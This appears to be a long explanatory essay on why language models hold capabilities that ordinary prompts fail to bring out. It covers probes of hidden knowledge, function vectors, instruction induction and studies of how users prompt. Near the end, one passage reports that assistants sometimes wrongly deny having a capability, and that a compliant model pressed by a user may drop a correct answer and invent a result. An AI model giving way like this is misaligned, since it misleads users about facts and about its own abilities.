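If a prompt requires an immediate answer to a problem of this kind, rewording the question will not help. Asking the model to show its working will. That request contains no information about the solution, so it is a reasonable prompt in Greenblatt's sense, and the model therefore has the capability. This probably explains much of the improvement in arithmetic that "Let's think step by step" produced in 2022. Ordinary users of today's reasoning models seldom run into this limitation, but evaluators can reintroduce it by switching reasoning off.

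The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, though, so they can't be used to work out how many written steps a particular school problem needs. Models can do some of the steps without writing them out. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models on invented facts such as "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python". The models could often combine an invented fact with a real one, saying who created Kevin's favourite language without writing "Python" first. They failed when both facts were invented, unless the two had appeared together in training or in the prompt.

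Extra tokens can also help a model when they contain no reasoning. In 2024, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* reported that rows of dots could replace written reasoning, but only after suitable training and only on certain problems that a model can split into parallel parts. Later models seem to need no special training for this. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately, and its accuracy rose from 45 to 51 per cent when the prompt included filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer. A test that only rules out written reasoning can therefore slightly understate what the model can do without it.

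### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

Written reasoning helps even with questions that take no intermediate steps to answer. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that it let models recall single facts that they otherwise effectively could not. The weights can evidently contain a fact that a plain question doesn't retrieve. However, a false fact invented during the reasoning makes a false answer more likely.

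Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to measure how common this is. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question q, they pair every correct candidate a with every incorrect candidate ã and calculate

K(q) = number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã) ÷ number of all pairs

where S is some way of scoring an answer. An *external* score uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its output. An *internal* score uses its hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. For the internal score, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads hidden states and estimates whether an answer is correct. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

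One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent. Pairing each of the two correct candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model's probability of generating each answer ranked the correct answer higher in three of the pairs, while the probe ranked it higher in all eight.

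The whole study tested three models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each question. On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best external score, but the gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

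An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples very probably has a chance below 0.3 per cent per sample under that prompt (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5 per cent), so repeating the question would be almost useless. Rewording the question might help. The study used only one wording for each fact, to save computing costs, so it doesn't rule out that another prompt would have produced the missing answers. When the researchers instead asked the models whether a proposed answer was true, the replies ranked the candidates more accurately than the generation probabilities did, for all three models. This helps a user only if somebody proposes the right answer.

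*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) varied the request much more, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In its terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the fact after reading the passage that leads up to it. A model *knows* the fact if it can answer four questions about it, in two wordings and two directions. For example, "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" reverses "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. In models with built-in reasoning, switching it on recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they encoded but didn't know without it.

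Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, because encoding requires success on either of two tasks and knowing requires success on all four questions. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance on every task would encode 99 per cent of the facts and know only 66 per cent. But the definitions can't explain the whole gap. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, yet the reverse questions were no harder when the models could choose from a list of answers. Reasoning also recovered at most about 20 per cent of the facts that a model didn't encode, a far smaller share than it recovered of encoded facts.

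In 104 comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between wordings close to the Wikipedia text and more natural ones. A synonym would therefore probably not have recovered the missing answers in *Inside-Out*, but surrounding text or written reasoning might have. The most effective surrounding text, the Wikipedia passage leading up to the answer, is hard for a user to get without also getting the answer.

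Researchers also disagree about what probes show. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested a tiny model with 0.6 billion weights on whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. It answered "yes" every time and scored 50 per cent, because half the conclusions were valid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. But the model's output probabilities also separated them, with an AUC of 0.89. "Yes" was always the more likely answer, but less so for most of the invalid conclusions.

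This problem affected Lacker's quiz of GPT-3. The odds depended on the question in the right way, through a(q), but b(p), the part that was the same for every question, was far off. Four worked examples corrected b(p) and raised accuracy to 81 per cent. Subtracting one fixed number from every score worked just as well. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90 per cent, presumably because reasoning adds computation as well as shifting the threshold.

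Villuri and colleagues conclude that much supposedly hidden knowledge is present in the output probabilities. But their threshold does not explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on how the answers are ranked, and a constant bias towards "yes" does not change the ranking. They also warn that a probe may respond to how an answer looks. When models wrote out whole conclusions, ten visible features, such as length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. This criticism applies less to answers that consist of a single name.

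*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives each request to an assistant three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes anything in the world, as booking a flight does. Probes on the internal activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights got all three labels right for 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of 920 requests. When asked for the labels in words, with four examples, the same models scored 54 to 69 per cent. However, simple classifiers that saw only the text of the request reached 83 to 86 per cent. Much of the information was therefore in the wording, which weakens the evidence that the models themselves had worked out the labels. The probes had a larger lead over the text classifiers on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, scoring about 60 per cent against at most 39.

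The comparison was also uneven, because the probes learned the categories from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models were given only four examples. Llama trailed its probe by 18 points on outside information but by only 1 point on changes to the world, where the instructions included a simple rule about verbs. Quite possibly, four examples were too few to convey what the researchers meant by "outside information", and the models were applying a slightly different definition. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might close the gap.

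### Capabilities that appear before their prompts do

The studies above all examined finished models. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) followed models through training and found that a model can gain a capability before ordinary prompts can bring it out. They used small diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, rather than language models. The models drew coloured shapes at 32 by 32 pixels, and the "prompt" was a set of numbers for properties such as colour and size.

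The researchers trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, and asked for small blue ones. At first, the models drew something closer to a combination they had already seen. After about 6,000 training steps, the researchers could get small blue circles by steering, which means adding the direction for "blue" to the model's internal numbers. Plain prompts began to work only after about 8,000 steps, and in some runs they never worked.

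The same steering had failed before step 6,000, so it must have relied on something the model learned later, rather than adding the blue from outside. An exaggerated prompt, which asked for a stronger blue than any in the training data, started to work at about the same time as steering. So an input could produce small blue circles, but it wasn't the natural one. Park and colleagues also took the part of the fully trained network that reads the prompt and put it into earlier versions of the model. Plain prompts then worked in those versions too, starting from about the point where steering did. The earlier versions had mainly lacked the connection between the prompt and the capability.

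Incomplete descriptions delayed that connection. Caption writers rarely mention that a strawberry is red, so an image generator may draw a red one when someone asks for a yellow strawberry. Park and colleagues imitated this by removing "red" from half of the prompts for red triangles. Exaggerated prompts for blue triangles worked after about 1,000 training steps, while plain prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

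In a more realistic test with photographs of faces, steering reliably produced women in hats, but plain prompts did not, even after two million training steps. Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general acquire hidden capabilities this way, but this is still a hypothesis for language models. Language model users can also rephrase a request in countless ways, whereas these image generators accepted only a few numbers as input.

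### Defaults that post-training sets

When developers turn a base model into an assistant, they also change which capabilities prompts bring out. In the Bayesian account's terms, post-training raises the prior probability of helpful and cautious replies and lowers that of most other ways to continue a text.

Two anecdotes are about recognizing an author from their writing, an ability that may be hidden in this way. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, reportedly used the base version of GPT-4 for help with some writing, and the model kept attributing the text to him. A Haskell programmer reportedly gave the base model two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds it generated a link to her drafts with her name in it. Both stories are second-hand, and neither includes a count of wrong guesses or a comparison with the assistant version on the same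 text.

A model may be able to infer who wrote a text but not name the author in response to an ordinary request. Pre-training plausibly favours this inference, because knowing the author helps to predict how the text continues. But an assistant is also trained not to make things up, which may discourage bold guesses about people. And someone who asks it to tidy up a paragraph gives it no reason to say who wrote it.

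The personality experiments by Bigelow and colleagues are better controlled. The researchers chose personalities that the models rarely adopted at first, and they describe two of these, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning, as behaviour that post-training suppresses. With more examples, the models' answers changed slowly and then abruptly, as the equation predicts when the prior is low and the evidence grows. But answering yes or no in character takes little skill, so the experiments test behaviour more than ability.

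Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, looked for a default in how models respond to ordinary requests. GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each wrote a total of 100 short stories and pieces of practical advice about everyday difficulties. None of the 300 texts solved the problem through a miracle or an unexplained coincidence. When Shigemura asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80 to 87 per cent of attempts.

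This is weak evidence for suppression by post-training. Shigemura judged all the texts alone, tested no base models and did not measure how often human authors would resort to a miracle when a character faces a deadline. The study does illustrate how easily a model's default behavior can hide something that a direct request brings out, though anybody could think of the request in this case.

Post-training does not cause every odd default. Villuri and colleagues also tested the base version of the tiny assistant model that answered yes to every logic question, and the base version said yes nearly every time too. A base model with four billion weights had no such bias, so the bias seems to come from small size and pre-training. Anyone who attributes a strange habit to post-training needs to compare the assistant with its base version.

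A model's default behavior can also work well for one kind of task and poorly for another. Developers have trained reasoning models largely on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that explicitly asking four such models to think step by step helped them recall facts for trivia questions, even though the request is unnecessary for mathematics. Further training on questions with checkable factual answers also improved their recall, which could eventually mean that users don't need to make the request.

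## When do an instruction and a set of examples call up the same function?

The school secretary can tell the model how to turn a teacher's note into a message, or can show it a few finished messages. Both count as task descriptions in Schlangen's formula, and ideally both would lead to the same function. But some tasks are easy to show with examples and hard to describe, and others are the reverse.

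Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, collected 24 simple language tasks and presented each one as five input–output pairs. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, had to apply the pattern to a new input. Five people had to put the pattern into words. These are some of the results:

| Task | Example | InstructGPT, correct from five examples | People who described the task correctly |
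|---|---|---|---|
| Larger animal | koala, snail → koala | 82% | 40% |
| Opposites | won → lost | 83% | 100% |
| Passive voice | The artist introduced the scientist. → The scientist was introduced by the artist. | 100% | 80% |
| Second letter | cat → a | 34% | 100% |

Given examples, InstructGPT usually picked the larger animal, but only two of the five people worked out that the rule was to choose by size. All five could state the instruction "write the second letter", yet the model wrote the correct letter from examples only a third of the time.

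The question matters to anyone who has to describe a task in words, as most chatbot users do. If examples and instructions put the model into the same internal state, a model that can do a task from examples should also be able to do it from some instruction, and the user only has to find that instruction. If the states differ, examples may bring out a capability that no natural instruction would.

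### Asking the model to name the task

Honovich and colleagues also had the model name the task. In their prompt, a friend had received an instruction and five inputs and had written an output for each. The prompt ended with "The instruction was", and the model completed the sentence. To grade the model's instruction, they gave it to InstructGPT with 100 new inputs and no examples, and counted the correct outputs. They called this score *execution accuracy*.

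InstructGPT's instructions averaged 43.6, compared with 66.4 for instructions written by people. Those from the original GPT-3, which is as large but was not trained on instructions, averaged 6.5.

InstructGPT produced the right opposite 83 per cent of the time from examples, but when it had to name the task, it wrote "Reverse the input" in 60 per cent of its attempts. Someone who already knows the task can read that as reversing the meaning, but when InstructGPT followed its own instruction, it spelled the words backwards. When the task was to put sentences into the passive voice, 98 per cent of its instructions were to swap the subject and the object, which turns "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors".

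Execution accuracy depends on both the instruction and the model that follows it, so an inaccurate description can still score well. InstructGPT often described the plural as "Add 's' to the end of each word", but when given this instruction, it turned "life" into "lives". GPT-3's most common answer for the passive voice was the useless phrase "The friend wrote the following output:". This phrase often led InstructGPT to put the sentence into the passive, and it scored higher than InstructGPT's own descriptions. A person looking for a prompt can therefore succeed with words that don't describe the task, even when a description that a human reader would accept fails.

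These results are from 2022, and today's models are much better at stating rules. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) shows an intermediate stage. A fine-tuned GPT-3 had to state the rule "The input contains the word 'bat' at least 3 times" and wrote "Repeats the word 'bat' and contains the word 'bat'", which is close but wrong.

Having to state a rule can still make a model worse at applying it. In *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave three models examples from biology and chemistry. The models generally did worse when they had to write down a rule before applying it than when they answered straight from the examples. In a more elaborate version, the model proposed five rules, tested them on the examples and refined the best one. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 39.1 per cent this way, against 43.8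 when it answered straight from the examples, while the other two models' scores hardly changed.

In *Think Through a Bottleneck*, Zhu (2026) got better results from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by splitting the work into separate calls. The model first writes how to read the inputs and what rule transforms them, and a later call turns the rule into a program. If the program fails on an example, the model has to correct the rule and write the program again, so it can't patch the program for that one case. On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5's score on a first run rose from 51.9 to 60.6 per cent. On puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, where earlier research had found that stating the rule lowers scores, the method reduced the loss, and with Gemini it produced a gain. But every call included the original examples, so the model never had to work from the written rule alone,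 as it must when a user gives only an instruction.

Some models learn logical rules for sorting coloured shapes about as well as people do, and *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) points out that people can learn a rule without being able to state it. The same may be true of models.

### Function vectors

If a model can produce opposites but can't name the task, it must represent the task internally in some other form. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for this representation in the attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in the text.

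They started with prompts made up of examples, such as pairs of opposites, and recorded each head's average output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer showed any pattern, and the model did much worse. Into these spoiled prompts they inserted the recorded average of one head at a time, and measured

effect of head a = P(correct answer, with a's average inserted) − P(correct answer, without it)

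A few heads had large effects across many tasks. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, Todd and colleagues chose the top ten of 448. The *function vector* for a task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

v(t) = ā₁(t) + ā₂(t) + … + ā₁₀(t)

To test the vector, they gave the model a single word, with no instruction or examples, and added v(t) to its internal numbers about a third of the way through the layers. Across six tasks, including opposites, capitals and French translation, accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent for GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. The test used only words that the model got right when it saw ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word", a test word and "it usually means", GPT-J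 almost never gave the opposite without the vector, but did so 68 per cent of the time with it.

Todd and colleagues argue that the vector triggers a procedure rather than carrying it out. Adding the vector in the late layers has little effect, presumably because too few layers remain to carry out the procedure. One vector could hardly contain the opposites of thousands of words, so that knowledge must be stored elsewhere in the network.

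### Do instructions lead to the same vector?

The vectors in that study all came from examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, also extracted vectors from instructions. They used about 50 of the same tasks, mainly on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, both as base models and after post-training. They got the instructions through instruction induction, having a much larger Llama read examples and write down the task, and kept the five that worked best for each task. In place of shuffled examples, they used texts unrelated to the task, such as Wikipedia passages or instructions for something else.

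In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare inputs from below 20 per cent to above 50. But they came mostly from different heads than the example vectors did. The 20 most influential heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had 7 in common in the 3-billion-parameter models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter models. Even 4 is more than expected by chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average.

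Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding either alone, which fits the common advice to give a model instructions as well as examples. However, adding the same vector twice sometimes helped about as much. Part of the benefit therefore came from a stronger intervention, but Davidson and colleagues did not determine how much.

They also moved instruction vectors from post-trained models into the corresponding base models. In three base models, accuracy rose nearly to the level the vectors had reached in the post-trained versions, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama showed little or no gain. At least in those three, the base model could apparently already do the tasks, and post-training had made the words of an instruction better at producing the state that starts the task. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in their image generators, which could draw small blue circles before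 a plain prompt could make them do it.

Davidson and colleagues point out that they can't rule out a common representation of instructions and examples that their method missed. Later work suggests this caution was justified. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept point in nearly unrelated directions when the examples are open questions rather than multiple-choice ones. The vectors evidently encode the format of the prompt as well as the task. An instruction and a list of examples also differ in format, so their vectors could differ even if the model represented the task itself in the same way.

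Opiełka and colleagues showed this mixing when they tried to make Llama 3.1 70B give the opposite of "salty" in a prompt that also contained examples of translation into French. A function vector from English examples of opposites raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but one from French examples promoted French words, and one from multiple-choice examples mainly promoted an opening bracket. The researchers then built *concept vectors* from heads whose output depends on the concept and very little on the format. These raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from, though they generally steered the model less strongly than function vectors in a matching format. Function vectors come from the heads that contribute most to the answer, and these are almost entirely different from the heads that best represent the concept.

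In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found more overlap between instructions and examples. They looked for attention heads whose output, when translated directly into vocabulary, describes the task. For a prompt about the capital of Japan, such a head yields "cities", and for a prompt about opposites it yields "opposite" or "reverse". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73 per cent of these heads were the same for instructions and examples across 17 tasks.

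The figures of 4 heads in 20 and 73 per cent are compatible because the studies selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues chose them by their effect on the answer, whereas Yang and colleagues chose them by whether their output could be read as a description. The second criterion was also lenient, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words fitted the task in as few as 10 per cent of the prompts. It also only works for tasks with simple names, where an instruction and examples seem most likely to call up the same function.

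Yang and colleagues can also explain some failures. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated the descriptive heads more weakly, and strengthening those heads corrected some of the answers. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and the Hwasong-6 missile with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*. The intended task was to name the producer (Dodge), but the model answered "America". The missile example fits "producer" and "country" equally well, and it strengthened the heads for countries at the expense of those for producers. The Bayesian account of examples predicts this competition between tasks, which an instruction to name the manufacturer would have avoided.

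### Examples without answers

A user who can neither name a task nor give correct examples has a harder problem. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to get around it by having a base model label the examples itself. Their method starts with about eight random labels and then adds and revises labels to increase the score

U = α · Σ log P(label of one example | all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

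The sum is large when the model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow one concept that the model has. The penalty for contradictions prevents inconsistent labels, such as marking two different answers to an arithmetic problem as correct. The constant α sets the balance between the sum and the penalty. The researchers then use the finished labels to prompt or fine-tune the model.

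On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Llama reached 90.9 per cent after training on its own labels and 92.0 after training on the correct ones. Another task was to guess which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five people were right 60 per cent of the time on the test pairs, and only 53.8 per cent of their labels for the training pairs were correct. Training on its own labels brought the model to 80 per cent, the same as training on correct labels, while prompting it with the human labels did worse. These people could not have used examples to show the model what they wanted, because examples describe a task only if their answers are right.

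Wen and colleagues also designed a task to defeat their method. In each pair of poems, the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun. The model was told only to pick the better poem, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that the method only works for concepts that are *salient* to the model, roughly those it readily applies to that task.

The model could surely detect the word "sun", but it had no evidence that the sun mattered. A single sentence from the person with the preference would probably have solved the problem. The secretary's unspoken wish to keep every date is a milder case, because a model can at least guess that dates matter to parents.

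Even a clear request may not call up the intended concept when another concept is more salient. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of related methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using political statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. The methods found the leaning when the prompt asked for it, but when the prompt asked whether the statements were true, nearly all of them still sorted the statements more by leaning than by truth. Although the tests covered a relative of Wen's method and not the method itself, they are a good reason not to assume that consistent labels follow the concept in the prompt.

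### Retrieved or built?

Chollet's picture of the prompt as a query to a database of programs fits the function vectors quite well. A small signal starts a procedure the network already contains, and the same signal works on new words and in new sentences. Examples can also work merely as a reminder. When earlier experiments scrambled the labels in a prompt's examples, models still did better than one would expect if they had to learn the task from those examples. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) attribute this to *task recognition*, in which a model identifies the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative". In *task learning*, the model works out from the examples which input gets which answer. They found that largely different attention heads do the two jobs.

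But retrieval can't explain every case. In one task, Lin and colleagues had the model translate DNA into amino acids using a randomly generated code instead of the natural one. There are far too many possible codes for a model to have memorised them all, so a model that translates correctly must have taken the code from the examples. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle also has its own rule. GPT-5.5 solved most of the puzzles, and it is hard to believe that it had a ready-made function for each one it solved.

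The model probably assembles such functions from parts it already has. Todd and colleagues could sometimes add two function vectors to get a vector for a combined task, though with limited success. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors tend to appear only at key tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. So even when the procedure is stored, the model has to construct the signal that starts it.

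On this view, a name or a reminder, such as "Translate into French", is enough for a familiar task. No short phrase would be enough for an unfamiliar one, such as applying a random genetic code, so the prompt must describe the rule or give examples from which the model can infer it.

Correct answers don't show which kind of task the model is performing. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often gave correct outputs without having abstracted the underlying rule, and stresses that a fair test needs examples that fit only one rule. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) points out that finding task information in hidden states doesn't show which parts of the intended concept the model has recovered either. Most of the vector experiments involved answers of a word or two, so they leave open whether a request like the secretary's, with its rules about tone, length and dates, corresponds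 to one internal signal, to several, or to nothing that anyone could extract and reuse.

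## What do ordinary users find, and what do they miss?

The researchers who extracted function vectors knew which task they were looking for and could search for it inside the model, but a chatbot user has only the text box. Users can miss a capability because they don't know the task is possible, can't describe it, or can't tell whether the prompt or the model caused a bad result. The school secretary, for example, may never think of giving the teachers' notes to a chatbot, may forget to mention the dates, or may not know why a deadline is missing.

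The measure D(S, C, B) applies to someone who is already looking for a capability. A person who never thinks of the task makes no attempts, so they don't find the capability even if almost any wording would have worked.

Designers of conventional software worry about two "gulfs" between a person and a machine. The person has to work out how to make the machine do something, and then what its response means. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models add a third, because users have to imagine the task, the instruction and a good result before typing anything. Its example is the request "Write a toast for Taylor". The user probably wants a warm five-minute speech for a retirement party, with a joke and a mention of golf, but working that out takes effort, and many people will type the short version.

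This account is based on cognitive psychology and an analysis of existing interfaces, without any participants. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a central design problem. Studies with participants show more clearly where people get stuck.

### Tasks that people don't think to request

Even skilled users overlook some of what AI tools can do. In *Getting good at AI takes time and practice*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) describes struggling to connect the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to other software until a brother pointed out that Copilot could install the connections itself. Goedecke also took a while to realise that coding agents could start a server and test their own changes, and more recently discovered that an agent could go through overnight messages at six in the morning.

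A plain sentence would do for any of these requests once someone has thought of it, so the prompts are natural in Schlangen's sense, but Goedecke still found them late. Wording does matter for pull request descriptions, the notes that explain a proposed code change, because Goedecke finds that models write them badly by default and well with the right prompt.

People guess what else a model can do from the answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these guesses. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question x correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question, x′, and could revise their estimate. The change in belief is

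Δ = b(x | x′) − b(x)

where b(x) is the estimate beforehand and b(x | x′) the estimate afterwards. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how one was answered did not change people's beliefs about the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, doesn't change what people expect on arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were more likely to change people's beliefs, and collected 18,972 responses in all. BERT predicted that people are more likely to revise their beliefs after a wrong answer (an average probability of 0.46) than after a right one (0.32), and the responses show a similar pattern.

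If people react the same way to failures caused by a poor prompt, one badly worded request could discourage them from trying related tasks. Vafa and colleagues varied the questions but not the prompts, so they didn't test this directly.

Users can also expect too much of a model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the better model solve a few problems may trust it with all of mathematics. If the three kinds of problem are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong, while the weaker model makes no mistakes because its user gives it only arithmetic. Real models have similar gaps. Llama 2 tracked which football player was in which position in one question but failed on an almost identical one.

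To compare eight real models, the researchers scored people's beliefs with

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where b is the belief that the model will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the weight on the model's wrong answers. They averaged this over many pairs of questions and scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. With α = 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. With α = 99, which suits a user who relies on a model only when at least 99 per cent sure, GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

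Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence, but the gap between the models is tiny. With α = 99, the score is almost exactly one minus the average belief on questions that the model gets wrong. For all eight models, people would have put the chance of success on those questions at a little over 60 per cent, so overconfidence was about as bad for the weak models as for GPT-4. These beliefs were also estimated with BERT, from respondents who judged an unnamed model after seeing one answer.

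*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) suggests that people correct their mistaken beliefs about an assistant's limits when they can see it fail. People who underestimate a model don't get this correction, because they don't try the task and so never see the model succeed.

### Descriptions that leave things out

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave ten people who weren't AI experts a tool for designing chatbots and asked them to write instructions for a bot that talks someone through a recipe. The tool let them test a prompt systematically, but they mostly tried whatever occurred to them. They expected the bot to take instructions as a person would, and they drew broad conclusions from very few results.

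A study of ten people using an early model is weak evidence for general claims, but a larger study found similar problems. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) asked 120 beginning programmers at three institutions to describe programming problems in words so that a model could write the code. The problems suited the students' level, and a program checked the code, so the students didn't have to judge it themselves. They still struggled to write prompts and to edit the ones that failed.

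The students may have lacked the right technical terms, or they may not have realised how much information the model needed. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the first explanation by changing the technical terms in prompts and the second by analysing how students edited their prompts. The information in the prompts mattered more than the terminology. This is encouraging for laypeople, who don't need to learn jargon. But they do need to notice what they have left out, which the secretary who forgot the dates failed to do.

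Missing information probably explains part of a much larger drop in accuracy in medicine. When Bean and colleagues (2026) gave language models complete written cases, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. Members of the public who consulted the same models about such cases identified one at most 34.5 per cent of the time. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), who cite the study in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, attribute the drop to incomplete descriptions of symptoms. That is unlikely to be the only cause, since a user can give a full description, receive a list containing the right condition and still choose the wrong one.

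### Is it the prompt or the model?

A user who gets a bad answer can try again, but it isn't obvious what to change. Someone who typed only "Write a toast for Taylor" hasn't worked out what the toast should contain, so has little to compare the result with. Subramonyam and colleagues expect such users to settle on the first draft and make small edits, missing better versions that a different prompt would have produced. They also observed that ChatGPT's interface kept no history of regenerated answers, so users couldn't easily compare the results of two wordings.

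The problem is worse when the user doesn't know the subject. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the rest of the internet. The first group averaged 23 prompts a day, and 60 per cent uploaded images for analysis. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without models became more convinced that models would have helped them. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the first group's loss of confidence doesn't seem to be due to harder work. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

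Some of the disappointment was justified. The models often gave wrong answers, and participants who used them requested laboratory materials sooner than the other group but chose the correct ones about as often. The study attributes the results to limits in both the models and how participants used them. Participants could not easily tell which was to blame, because a novice who can't recognise a wrong answer doesn't know to rephrase the question.

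Users can't reliably find out what a model can do by asking it. In the programming study, some assistants said they lacked a capability, and users insisted that the assistants had it. Insisting can be sensible, since a model can be wrong about its own abilities. But according to the study, models differ in how readily they abandon a correct answer under pressure. A user who keeps pushing a compliant model may get an invented result and mistake it for a hidden capability.

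### What do the usage figures measure?

Small studies can't show how much people miss overall, and companies have tried to estimate this from their usage records. OpenAI's policy report *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) uses the term *capability overhang* for the gap between what AI tools can do and how the typical person uses them. To measure this gap, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working towards an answer. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user.

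Each message from heavy users led to nearly three times as much reasoning, and if the two ratios roughly multiply, these users also sent somewhat more than twice as many messages. The report also says that among monthly active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19 per cent had never used data analysis, 14 per cent had never used reasoning, and 12 per cent had never used search.

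These figures show that people use the same product very differently, but they don't by themselves show that the median user is missing something. A novelist uses a word processor far more than someone who writes two letters a year, but the letter writer may have everything they need. Token counts also measure how much work the model does, and a user can get a great deal from a short answer. OpenAI acknowledges that its comparison is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't measure the upper limit of what the tools can do.

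*OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, an article on the German technology news site Heise, points out that OpenAI would benefit most from increased use. It also suggests that the 19 per cent who had never used data analysis may have no data to analyse. That objection is fair, but it applies less to reasoning, which improves answers to many kinds of question. Some of the 14 per cent who had never used reasoning were probably getting worse answers than they could have had.

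OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. As Heise notes, such figures don't establish causation. People whose work suits these features would probably both use them more and save more time.

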